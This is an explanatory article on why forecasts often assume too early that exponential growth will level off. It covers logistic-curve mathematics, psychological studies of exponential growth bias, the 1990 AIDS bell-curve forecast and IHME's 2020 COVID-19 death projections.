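# Forecasts that wrongly assume growth will level off

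## Growth rates, ceilings and what "levelling off" means

Forecasts of a growing quantity depend on how long the forecaster assumes the growth will last. Epidemics, populations, solar power and some measures of what AI systems can do have each grown for long stretches by a similar proportion in every period. Such growth cannot last for ever, because an epidemic runs out of people to infect and a product runs out of buyers, so forecasters often project a slowdown. Many have projected it too early, some of them year after year for the same quantity. Others have made the opposite mistake and extrapolated growth that had looked steady but then stopped.

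Simple mathematics explains why it is so hard to predict from past figures when growth will slow. "Levelling off" also needs a precise definition, because forecasts that fit the phrase can differ nearly threefold after ten years.

### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it increases in a unit of time, such as 10% a year. A town that gains 1,000 inhabitants every year has a constant absolute increase but a falling growth rate, because 1,000 is a smaller share of a larger population.

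Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant: y = y0 × e^(rt), where y0 is the starting value and r the growth rate. (Strictly, r is the continuous rate, slightly below the yearly percentage; growth of 10% a year corresponds to an r of 0.095.) An exponentially growing quantity takes the same time to double however large it has become. This doubling time is 0.693/r, or about 7.3 years at 10% a year. Growth of 9% a day is the same as doubling every eight days, and *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* used both phrasings in its experiments. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

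An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exponentially, then slows and approaches a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity, r is the growth rate while y is still tiny compared with K, and t0 is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. *What Can We Learn from the Time Evolution of COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020) applies this formula to infections in Slovenia. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) writes the logistic curve in terms of its starting value, y0, as K·y0·e^(rt)/(K - y0 + y0·e^(rt)). In that form, the curve becomes a plain exponential as K grows without limit.

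On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 - y/K), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling K already used up. The absolute increase per unit of time is that rate times y, and it peaks at rK/4 when y = K/2. Each period adds more than the last until this peak, called the inflection point, and less afterwards. If an epidemic's cumulative cases follow a logistic curve, a plot of its daily new cases therefore shows a hump that peaks at the inflection point.

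The logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint. Real slowdowns have no obligation to be, and other S-curves bend more gradually or more abruptly.

### Three different forecasts called "levelling off"

Suppose a quantity rose from 100 to 120 last year, a growth rate of 20%. A forecaster who expects it to level off may mean that it will stay at 120. Or the forecaster may mean that the yearly increase will stay at 20, in which case the growth rate starts falling at once. Or the forecaster may see the recent 20% as a burst and expect growth to return to a slower long-run rate, say 5% a year. The constant-growth benchmark, which assumes that the recent growth rate continues, is a baseline for comparing all three forecasts.

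| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth rate in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level stops rising | 120 | 120 | 0% |
| The yearly increase stays at 20 | 220 | 320 | 6.7% |
| The growth rate returns to 5% a year | 153 | 195 | 5% |
| Constant-growth benchmark | 299 | 743 | 20% |

A return to 5% a year gives a lower forecast than a constant yearly increase for four decades, but overtakes it in the 44th year because it is still exponential growth, with no ceiling. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the others. For example, a physical limit on the total supports the assumption that the level will stop rising at some point, but has no bearing on whether last year's growth was a burst.

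The meaning of "levelling off" also depends on which quantity a chart shows. If a forecast assumes that factories will install the same number of machines every year, a chart of yearly installations is flat, while a chart of all machines in use rises in a straight line. People can therefore disagree about whether the forecast includes any growth.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

When a quantity following a logistic curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, it still grows at 95% of its starting rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate, and at 25% it grows at 75%. A quantity that began by growing 20% a year would be growing 19%, 18% and 15% a year at those points.

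Ordinary noise can hide declines of this size. Suppose a statistical office measures the quantity once a year with a typical error of 5%. Each year's growth is calculated from two such measurements, so its error is about 8 percentage points, and a true fall in growth from 20% to 15% can't be distinguished from noise. More years of data help, but the quantity keeps approaching its ceiling while the office collects them. On a logistic curve, rising from 5% to 25% of the ceiling takes about 2.7 of the original doubling times, and rising from 25% to the inflection point takes only 1.6 more. By the time the slowdown is clear in the data, the forecast has lost much of its usefulness.

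This example illustrates the same point with levels instead of rates. Two curves are both at 1 today and have the same r, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 100.

| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 7.48 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 24.4 |

By the time the exponential has doubled, a tenfold difference in the ceiling has made a difference of 8% in the data. Four doublings later, the curves differ by a factor of three. In practice the ceilings are harder to tell apart than in this example, because the forecaster does not know r and has to estimate it from the same data. If r is set for each curve to match today's growth rate, the values after one doubling are 1.94 and 1.99, less than 3% apart.

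Long before the midpoint, the term e^(-r(t - t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the logistic curve is close to K·e^(-r·t0) × e^(rt). The ceiling K and midpoint t0 affect this early curve only through the combination K·e^(-r·t0). Early data can determine r and that combination, but not the ceiling itself, because a ceiling ten times as high with a midpoint 3.3 doubling times later gives practically the same early curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that forecasting an S-curve means estimating the strength of a damping term that may be invisible in the initial data.

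Simulations show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. For his post *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook generated 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find an answer when all the points came from well before the midpoint, though in that run the noise was larger than the curve itself over most of the range. It also failed when the points ran right up to the midpoint. When the points continued until the curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. A reader of the post tried a Bayesian method on 10,000 points from the early tail. It estimated the growth rate well but the ceiling and midpoint poorly, as expected from the algebra.

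*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve were enough to estimate the growth rate together with the starting value, but gave an extremely wide confidence region for the growth rate together with the ceiling. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg and colleagues conclude that S-curves fitted to time series tend to predict badly, however well they match the past, unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used an epidemic model to argue that the peak could not be forecast accurately.

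The uncertainty described so far justifies wide error bars, since forecasts could miss in either direction, but they may also lean towards low ceilings. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. Forecasters probably add to this bias by keeping only the fits that look believable, though that is conjecture. When the latest points happen to run high, the best fit has no finite ceiling, and the software returns an error or an absurdly large number, which a forecaster would probably discard. A forecaster is more likely to keep the S-curve with a believable ceiling that the software returns when those points happen to run low.

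A logistic S-curve's better fit to past data does not show that growth will level off. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the logistic has one more adjustable number and can always fit the same data, on the same scale, at least as well. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, discusses an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons (the length of task an AI system can complete). It accepts that exponential growth ends but argues that it need not end at the time someone analyses it.

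Forecasters can still estimate ceilings. *Forecasting* describes a study that made 35,000 S-curve fits to simulated data and tabulated the expected uncertainty according to how much of the curve the data cover and how noisy each point is. A forecaster is in a far better position when the ceiling is known independently of the curve, for example from a count of the households in a town. If the growth rate is also fixed, early data are enough to locate the midpoint.

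### Fitting on a linear or a logarithmic scale

Forecasters usually fit curves by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between curve and data. The result depends on the scale they use to measure the gaps.

If a series has grown from 1 to 100 and a fitted curve misses both the first and last points by 10%, the errors on a linear scale are 0.1 and 10, and their squares are 0.01 and 100. The last point therefore contributes 10,000 times as much to the total squared error as the first. In any series that has grown exponentially for a while, the last few points almost entirely determine a least-squares fit on a linear scale. If those points are slightly low, because reports arrive late or the last quarter was poor, the fitted curve flattens to match them, which lowers the estimated ceiling.

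On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss counts the same anywhere in the series. This suits counts that are typically wrong by some percentage. If an instrument is off by the same amount at every level, a linear fit is better, because a logarithmic fit would give full weight to small early values that are mostly error. Zero also has no logarithm, which is a problem in the first weeks of an epidemic. If the estimated ceiling changes a lot when the forecaster switches scales, it depends more on the choice of scale than on the data.

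### How people underestimate exponential growth

Many forecasts rely on judgement alone, without curve fitting, and psychologists have found a consistent error in this kind of judgement. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define exponential growth bias as the tendency to intuitively treat exponential functions as closer to straight lines than they are.

In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants an index of air pollution for five consecutive years, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked some of them for an intuitive prediction five years further on. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five more years of the same growth gives 22,026. According to *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022), 90% of the participants gave answers below half the correct value,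 and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

These errors are systematic. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that the 1975 answers fit a simple model in which people correctly multiply by a constant factor each year but use a factor that is far too small. The typical participant took account of about 20% of the exponent when looking at numbers and 4% when looking at a graph. At 20%, five years of growth are treated as one, which gives a prediction of about 400 for the pollution index. At 4%, the prediction is about 180. Even adding the last yearly increase of 93 five times would have given 613.

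In one experiment, people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students series such as one rising from 3 to 148, divided into three, five or seven points. Students who saw seven points gave predictions about a third as large as those of students who saw three, probably because people attend to the differences between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points get closer together.

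Students in the 1978 experiment gave answers that were far too low even though the instructions told them to assume that pollution "goes on uninhibited", so a sensible belief that pollution cannot multiply for ever does not easily explain their error. Such a belief cannot explain the errors in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, a study from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, because its participants estimated case numbers for five days that had already passed. Their estimates formed a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The bias is therefore a mistake about how much continued growth adds up to, separate from any belief that growth will stop. An official who fits a logistic curve by computer does not necessarily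 share this bias, but the bias could well make a flat projection look more reasonable than it is.

The error also appears outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman used American household surveys that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. People who answer $1,200 often say 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the debt each month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households with a larger error of this kind borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households also had lower net worth, but no more long-term debt relative to income. This is a correlation in survey data, and people who are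 bad at interest arithmetic may differ in ways that the surveys missed.

How a chart presents growth strongly affects how accurately people extrapolate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study run during the pandemic, 122 participants each extrapolated 20 charts of a growing epidemic. They underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear scale and the epidemic was already well advanced. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, their estimates were close to correct.

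## AIDS in the United States: a bell curve fitted in 1990

In March 1990 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a forecast that the AIDS epidemic in the United States had already passed its peak. Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California took the yearly number of new cases from 1982 to 1987 and projected later years using Farr's law, a nineteenth-century idea that epidemics rise and fall along a roughly symmetrical bell curve. According to The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990), they expected new cases to fall to a low level before 2000 and the total to reach 200,000 by 1995.

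If yearly cases follow a bell curve, cumulative cases follow an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. The forecast was therefore also an estimate of that ceiling, based only on data from before the inflection point.

### Farr's law and the second ratio

William Farr set out his law in 1840, in a report to the Registrar General of England and Wales. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2021), in *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data*, describe it as Farr's conviction that slowing growth leads to a peak and then a decline. The law did not include a mechanism to explain this pattern.

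Some epidemics of his century do look like this. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* (Olson and Reluga, 2024) reprints the surgeon John Cross's monthly count of smallpox deaths in Norwich in 1819: 15 in April, then 73, 156, 142, 84, 42 and 10 in October. Cross thought that the disease had run out of people to infect. Smallpox kills within weeks, so a count of deaths follows the spread of infection closely. AIDS appears years after infection with HIV, the virus that causes it, so a count of AIDS cases lags far behind the spread of infection.

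In Farr's method, a forecaster divides each year's cases by the previous year's to get a yearly ratio, so a ratio of 1.5 means growth of 50%. The forecaster then divides each yearly ratio by the one before it to get a second ratio, which measures how quickly growth is slowing. Under Farr's law, this second ratio is constant and below 1. To project the next year's cases, the forecaster multiplies the latest yearly ratio by the second ratio, then multiplies the latest case count by the result. Repeating both steps gives the projection for the year after.

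Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, reports that Bregman and Langmuir used a second ratio of 0.8647. Anyone can retrace their steps from the published figures. They started from 19,333 cases in 1987 and projected 21,978 for 1988, a yearly ratio of 1.137. Multiplying this by the second ratio gives 0.983 for 1989. Because this is below 1, cases fall slightly, to 21,604. The next yearly ratio is 0.850, which gives 18,363 cases in 1990. Repeating the calculation for five more years gives 921 cases in 1995, close to the 920 cases of 1982.

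The peak in this projection comes from the arithmetic. Suppose an epidemic starts with 100 cases, quadruples in the second year and has a constant second ratio of 0.5:

| Year | Yearly ratio | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 1 | 800 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 100 |

Repeatedly multiplying any yearly ratio by a number below 1 shrinks it towards zero. The ratio eventually drops below 1, and from then on cases fall. With a second ratio of 0.9, the same epidemic would still peak, but in year 15. A forecaster who adopts a constant second ratio below 1 has therefore assumed a peak before looking at any data, and can use the data only to estimate its date and height.

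The symmetry follows in the same way. If the first count is x0, the first yearly ratio is R and the second ratio is k, then the count after n years is x0 × R^n × k^(n(n-1)/2). Its logarithm is a quadratic function of n, so the epidemic is a parabola on a logarithmic scale and a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, on a linear one. Huang and colleagues credit this observation to John Brownlee, who made it in 1907. (Forecasters fitted bell curves again in 2020, to deaths from COVID-19.)

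The evidence that the second ratio for AIDS was constant consisted of only four values, because six yearly counts give five yearly ratios and four second ratios. The projection is also very sensitive to the value chosen. If the second ratio had been 0.95 from 1987 onwards, with growth up to that year as in the fitted curve, the peak would have moved from 1988 to 1992 and been 60% higher.

### The forecast and the later counts

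The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks AIDS, kept revising its counts as late reports came in. The table compares the forecast with the revised counts of each year's diagnoses, for adults and children combined, from CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* (2000). The constant-growth benchmark assumes that diagnoses kept growing by 50% a year, as they did from 1986 to 1987 in the same counts.

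| Year | Bregman and Langmuir | Later CDC count | Constant-growth benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 19,333 (data) | 29,092 | 29,092 (data) |
| 1988 | 21,978 | 36,099 | 43,700 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 43,474 | 65,600 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 49,511 | 98,400 |
| 1995 | 921 | 69,774 | 750,000 |

Yearly diagnoses peaked in 1993, at about 79,900. The cumulative count passed 200,000, the forecast's total for 1995, at the end of 1990, nine months after the forecast appeared. By the end of October 1995 the total stood at 501,310, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Than 500,000 AIDS Cases Reported in U.S* (1995). (The forecast's own yearly figures, with the gaps filled in by the same second ratio, add up to only about 145,000. The Globe and Mail did not explain the difference, which may be an allowance for unreported cases.)

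Changes in the definition of AIDS explain part of the error. CDC widened its definition in 1987 and again in 1993, and the data that Bregman and Langmuir used for 1987 were a third lower than the later count for that year. But the forecast also got the direction wrong. It predicted 5% fewer cases in 1990 than in 1987, while the later counts show 70% more. In the statistical appendix to its 1990 projections, CDC estimated that about 15% of recent cases would not have met the pre-1987 definition. Taking 15% off the later count for 1990 still leaves about 42,000 cases, more than twice the forecast. The 1993 change had a larger effect on the height and date of the peak, and *HIV and AIDS*, CDC's review of the epidemic up to 2000, links that change to the peak.

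The benchmark also did badly, at twice the actual count in 1990 and more than ten times the count in 1995. Bregman and Langmuir were right that growth was slowing, and their estimate of how fast it had been slowing was close. In the revised counts, the second ratio averaged 0.87 up to 1987, compared with their 0.8647. But it was 0.83 in 1988, 0.97 in 1989 and 0.95 in 1990, and it rose above 1 in 1991 and 1992, which means that growth sped up again, perhaps partly because of the new definition.

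A forecaster who had simply assumed the same yearly increase as in 1987, about 9,700 more cases each year, would have predicted 87,000 cases for 1993, not far above the actual 79,900. The growth rate fell, in other words, while the yearly number of cases went on rising for another five years. (This comparison flatters the simple forecast a little, since nobody in 1988 had the revised counts.)

Official forecasters had been making the opposite error. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, a review of AIDS forecasting, notes that the CDC's projections were too high at first and came down in successive editions. The CDC's 1986 and 1988 forecasts extended recent trends, and the growth of AIDS cases slowed abruptly in mid-1987. So there were good reasons in 1990 to distrust extrapolation, but they were not evidence for a peak in 1988.

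The eventual decline was not symmetrical either. Much of it was due to the combination drug treatments of the mid-1990s, which could not have been predicted from cases up to 1987. New diagnoses then held at about 38,000 a year from 1999 to 2008, according to a history of the epidemic distributed by the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health. Bregman and Langmuir had also expected cases to continue, but at a low endemic level.

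### What critics already knew in 1990

The journal printed the study with two critical editorials by researchers at CDC and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor told reporters that this was unusual, but that three reviewers had urged him to publish the study and that the historical approach might be right.

According to Nishiura, one of the editorials, by Mitchell Gail and Ron Brookmeyer, objected that surveys in the late 1980s implied about five times as many people had HIV as the forecast predicted would ever develop AIDS. The forecast could be right only if roughly four in five people with the virus never developed AIDS.

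The survey estimates of how many Americans had HIV were rough, but even the lowest was well above 200,000. *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, by Karon, Dondero and colleagues, reports the conclusions of a workshop that CDC held with 70 specialists in the autumn of 1989. The best estimate was that about 1 million Americans had HIV. The lowest estimate derived from surveys was about 300,000. It was based on applicants for military service, and the armed forces discouraged gay men and people who injected drugs from applying.

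The long incubation period explains how so many infections could exist with so few cases. Most analysts at the workshop assumed a median of about ten years between infection and AIDS. Karon and colleagues estimate that 750,000 people already had HIV at the beginning of 1986. If the median was about ten years, most of them would not develop AIDS until the 1990s, when the bell curve predicted that cases would dwindle. The drug zidovudine could delay the disease, but only for a time.

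New infections had already peaked by then. According to CDC's review, they reached about 150,000 a year in the mid-1980s, then fell to about 40,000 a year from 1992 onward. Bregman and Langmuir applied Farr's law to diagnoses, which reflected infections from many earlier years. The law might have done better on a yearly series of infections, but none existed.

The objection was limited because a count of infected people gives a rough minimum for the eventual number of AIDS cases if no better treatment arrives, but is little help in predicting how many will appear in a particular year.

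### Back-calculation

Statisticians could use a method called back-calculation to work out, from the observed AIDS cases and the distribution of incubation times, how many people must have caught HIV in each earlier year. The number of cases in year t is the sum, over all earlier years s, of the infections in year s multiplied by the probability that AIDS follows after t - s years.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of infected people develop AIDS two years after infection and another 4% after three years. If the virus arrived in year 1 and doctors see 200 cases in year 3, then 10,000 people must have caught it in year 1. Those people account for another 400 cases in year 4. If doctors see 1,000 cases that year, the remaining 600 must come from 30,000 infections in year 2, so the 1,200 cases seen so far imply a total of 40,000 infections.

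From the same numbers we can forecast that in year 5 the people infected in year 1 will produce 600 cases and those infected in year 2 will produce 1,200, so there will be at least 1,800 cases even if nobody caught the virus after year 2. Cases can keep rising after infections have stopped. A bell curve fitted only to the cases cannot account for this, because it leaves out infected people who are still well.

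Back-calculation estimates recent infections poorly, because few people develop AIDS within two years of infection and the case counts therefore carry almost no information about the latest ones. The results also depend heavily on assumptions about incubation times, which zidovudine was beginning to lengthen. As a result, the workshop's back-calculations of the number of people with HIV ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million.

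For new AIDS cases, CDC combined back-calculation with extrapolation and projected 52,000 to 57,000 diagnoses in 1990 and 61,000 to 98,000 in 1993. Without the allowance for cases that doctors never reported, these ranges are about 44,000 to 48,000 and 52,000 to 83,000. Later counts were 49,511 and 79,871, so the 1990 range was slightly too low and the 1993 range was correct, though the wider definition of AIDS helped. The top of the 1993 range was 1.6 times the bottom, which is a fair indication of how much anyone could have known about that year three years ahead.

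Specialists quickly dismissed the bell-curve forecast, and Nishiura thinks it had little effect on American public health. It lasted longer outside the field. One policy review listed it as merely "a more conservative estimate". Peter Duesberg, who attributed AIDS to drug use and other non-contagious causes, cited the bell curve as theoretical support.

### The Japanese projections

Forecasters in Japan made the opposite mistake in the same decade. A health ministry working group used the HIV infections reported from 1985 to 1992 to predict infections and AIDS cases. Nishiura compared the predictions with figures up to 2004. The AIDS predictions were clearly too high for all three groups he examined: heterosexual men, heterosexual women, and men who have sex with men.

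To account for unreported infections, the working group multiplied reported infections by 5.1, because about 19.6% of AIDS patients, or one in 5.1, had received an HIV diagnosis before they fell ill. It then assumed that yearly infections would keep rising linearly. To convert infections into AIDS cases, it used a fixed distribution of incubation times, under which half of infected people develop AIDS within about eight and a half years.

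Nishiura faults both the multiplier and the straight line. The share of AIDS patients with an earlier diagnosis need not match the share of all infected people with one, and the group had not properly tested whether infections would keep rising steadily. A straight line is a cautious assumption for an epidemic because it implies a falling percentage growth rate, but here it still produced too high a forecast.

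The Japanese model accounted for the incubation period, which the American forecast had ignored, but a wrong assumption about future infections still led to errors in its projected AIDS cases several years later. These errors may be smaller than they appear, because from 1999 Japan's official AIDS totals left out patients whose HIV infection doctors had already reported, which lowered the counts for the last years of the comparison.

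## COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020: the IHME projections

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected that COVID-19 would kill about 81,000 people in the United States by early August. Three weeks later it had cut that figure to about 60,000. Johns Hopkins University had counted 156,668 deaths by the evening of 4 August, according to AFP's *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020).

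According to CNN's *US coronavirus predictions are shifting. Here's why* (2020), the IHME model was the main one for the White House "and pretty much everyone else". IHME forecast that cumulative deaths would level off completely, so that the total stopped rising. It expected fewer than ten deaths a day by the first week of June, but the United States recorded 1,302 on 4 August.

### A bell curve for daily deaths

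Most epidemic forecasters use transmission models, which follow people as they move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. The simplest is called SIR, after the initials of those groups. In March 2020 such models generally implied that 25% to 70% of the population would catch the virus and that millions of Americans would die. IHME objected that the models left out how people and governments respond. Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began, had imposed strict distancing on 23 January. By mid-March it had at most one new infection a day, and less than 0.5% of its population had tested positive.

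IHME therefore skipped transmission and fitted a curve directly to deaths. It trusted deaths more than cases because testing varied so much from place to place. *Appendix B*, IHME's technical description of the model, gives the curve for cumulative deaths per head:

D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(α(t - β)))

Here erf, the error function, is a standard S-shaped function that rises from -1 to 1. The ceiling is p, the speed of the rise depends on α, and β is the inflection point. Deaths per day are the slope of this curve:

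D'(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(-α²(t - β)²)

This is a Gaussian, the same bell curve that Farr's law produces. The formula depends on time only through the square of t - β, the distance from the peak, so deaths must fall as fast as they rose and cannot peak again. *Appendix B* lists the rigidity of such curves as an advantage, because it makes forecasts more stable.

IHME had first tried the logistic curve, but the bell curve fitted the available data better. Almost no place had passed its peak, so the comparison mostly used data from the rising half of the curve, although the choice of curve matters most for the falling half. Long after the peak, daily deaths on a logistic curve fall by a nearly constant percentage each day. On a bell curve that percentage keeps growing, so deaths approach zero much sooner.

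Early data don't determine where an S-curve will level off, and in late March only 27 states had enough deaths for IHME to fit a curve. IHME therefore also used information about social distancing. It scored each state by counting the days from when its death rate passed 0.31 per million until it had at least three of four measures in force: closed schools, closed non-essential businesses, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. A day with one measure counted as about two-thirds of a day, and a day with two measures as one-third. A state that spent six days with no measures and three days with one therefore scored eight. A higher score meant a later peak or, in some of the model versions that IHME averaged, a higher ceiling. IHME assumed that states that had not yet adopted all the measures would do so within a week.

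To convert the score into a peak, IHME used places where deaths had already peaked. In March, Wuhan was the only one. By 5 April, IHME (2020) could add seven European regions: Madrid and Castile-La Mancha in Spain, and Lombardy, Piedmont, Liguria, Tuscany and Emilia-Romagna in Italy. Deaths in these regions had only just begun to fall, so IHME could use them to estimate how long deaths take to peak after a lockdown, but not yet how slowly deaths fall afterwards.

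### Revisions from March to May

IHME revised the projection every few days. The ranges in the table are 95% prediction intervals, each meant to have a 95% chance of containing the actual total.

| Published in 2020 | Projected deaths by early August | 95% range | Range includes 156,668? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | Yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | No |
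| 8 April | 60,415 | – | – |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 | Yes |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | No |
| 22 April | 67,641 | 48,058 to 123,157 | No |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 | No |
| 29 April | 72,433 | – | – |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | Yes |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378 to 207,364 | Yes |

Live Science attributed the drop on 8 April partly to new data from places where the epidemic had already peaked, such as Spain and Italy. The range for 13 April comes from an IHME statement quoted by The Daily Wire. On 17 April IHME lowered the total again, because mobile phone data suggested that people in some states, especially in the South, had cut their movements earlier than it had estimated. In the same announcement, it named four states that might relax some distancing from 4 May if they had strong testing and contact tracing.

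IHME also announced on 17 April that daily deaths might have peaked two days earlier, at 2,481. A single bell curve with that peak and IHME's projected total of 60,308 deaths has a standard deviation of 9.7 days. Two weeks after the peak, it gives about 880 deaths a day, falling by about 14% a day. IHME added up separate curves for the states, so its national curve was not exactly this one. The country was still reporting more than 2,000 deaths a day two weeks after the peak, according to International Business Times' *US Coronavirus Death Toll Estimate Surges To 72,433*. On 29 April the toll was 61,669, above the total that IHME had projected for August 12 days before.

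That evening IHME published a projected August total of 72,433 deaths, which The Washington Times (2020) reported as a small reduction from the 74,073 projected two days earlier. At 2,000 deaths a day, the country would reach the new total in less than six days.

IHME forecast the peak fairly well. In March it projected more than 2,300 deaths a day by the second week of April. On 5 April it projected a peak of 3,130 on 16 April, which was one day late and about a quarter too high. But its projected total was only about half the eventual count, so the deaths it missed came after the peak. Some of them resulted from a new rise in cases in southern and western states at the end of June, which a curve with one peak could not include.

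During April, IHME switched from fitting one bell curve per state to fitting a weighted sum of 13, with peaks two days apart. The sum could reproduce a flat or lopsided top, but its peaks spanned only 24 days. After the last peak, the combined curve still had to fall like a bell curve.

By 27 April the data showed the slow decline. The Miami Herald quoted IHME as attributing the increase to 74,073 projected deaths partly to "flatter and thus longer epidemic peaks" in many states. GeekWire, reporting on the same update, said the projection also rose because daily deaths were not falling very quickly after the peak. On 4 May IHME combined the curve with a transmission model, which could represent a resurgence if people had more contact, and the projection jumped to 134,475. This was 14% below the actual count, and the 20 May projection was 8% below it.

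The simple alternatives to a bell curve also did badly. On 8 April the toll was about 14,000 and had just risen by a record 1,858 in a day, or at least 13%. At that rate, the constant-growth benchmark would predict more deaths than the United States has people by early July. A forecaster who assumed on 29 April that deaths would stay at 2,000 a day would have predicted about 256,000 by 4 August, 63% too high. IHME's 29 April forecast was 54% too low. IHME correctly predicted that daily deaths would fall, but they still averaged about 980 a day from then until 4 August.

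### Errors in the next-day forecasts

IHME also published daily forecasts for each state, which other researchers could check within hours. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these forecasts with the deaths that Johns Hopkins recorded, but did not examine the model's assumptions.

If 95% intervals are accurate, about 5% of states should have death counts outside them on any day. For IHME's one-day-ahead forecasts for 30 March to 2 April, the shares were 73%, 67%, 76% and 51%. The direction of the errors also changed from day to day. On 30 March, 47% of states had fewer deaths than the bottom of their interval and 26% had more than the top. The next day, 16% were below and 51% were above. Reporting may explain some of this, since 30 March was a Monday and weekend deaths are often recorded late.

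More recent data did not make IHME's forecasts more accurate in that first week. The number of deaths on 1 April fell within IHME's forecast interval in 43% of states when the forecast was published three days ahead, 37% when it was published two days ahead, and only 24% when it was published the day before.

IHME's early intervals reflected how precisely the curve fitted the data, assuming the curve was the right one. Aleksandr Aravkin, one of IHME's modellers, explains that it switched to a backtest from 5 April. IHME refitted the model to the data available at earlier dates, recorded how far the resulting predictions missed, and used those errors to set the width of new intervals. Coverage then improved greatly. On most days from 4 to 29 April, more than 80% of states had death counts inside their next-day interval, and on 17 April all of them did.

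Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts had not become more accurate, and they attribute the better coverage to the wider intervals. They doubt that intervals so wide could guide decisions about ventilators or staff. This seems a little harsh, since a wide interval is more useful than a narrow one that is usually wrong. However, the backtest probably could not make the range for August wide enough, because in April there were only a few weeks of data to test against and almost no examples of a long decline. Errors in forecasting that decline mattered most for the total, and the backtest could not measure them.

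A model can therefore forecast the next day's deaths well and the total badly, or the other way round. The next day's deaths depend mainly on people who are already seriously ill, while the August total depended on three more months of infections. After IHME's major revision in early May, deaths in between 45% and 77% of states again fell outside the next-day intervals on 2 to 5 May, mostly because IHME had predicted too many deaths. The same revision moved the projected August total much closer to the actual number, though it was still too low.

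The daily errors do show one sign of the larger problem. In the first half of April, the typical error was often an overestimate. From 17 April until the end of the month, according to Marchant and colleagues, IHME typically predicted too few deaths for the next day. In those two weeks, just after the national peak, the bell curves were starting to fall but actual deaths were not.

### How much reopening explains

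IHME defended itself on 20 May in *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020). It had assumed that all states would keep strict distancing until at least the end of May, but they had not. It also pointed out that it had built the model to forecast when hospitals would be under most strain, not when the epidemic would end.

From the beginning, IHME had stated its assumption about distancing. In its 5 April announcement, director Christopher Murray warned that the epidemic would change "dramatically for the worse" if people relaxed. He told NPR (2020) in April that the epidemic could return to its level at the time within weeks. When IHME changed the model on 4 May, it expected 31 states to have eased distancing by 11 May, and people were already moving around more in most states.

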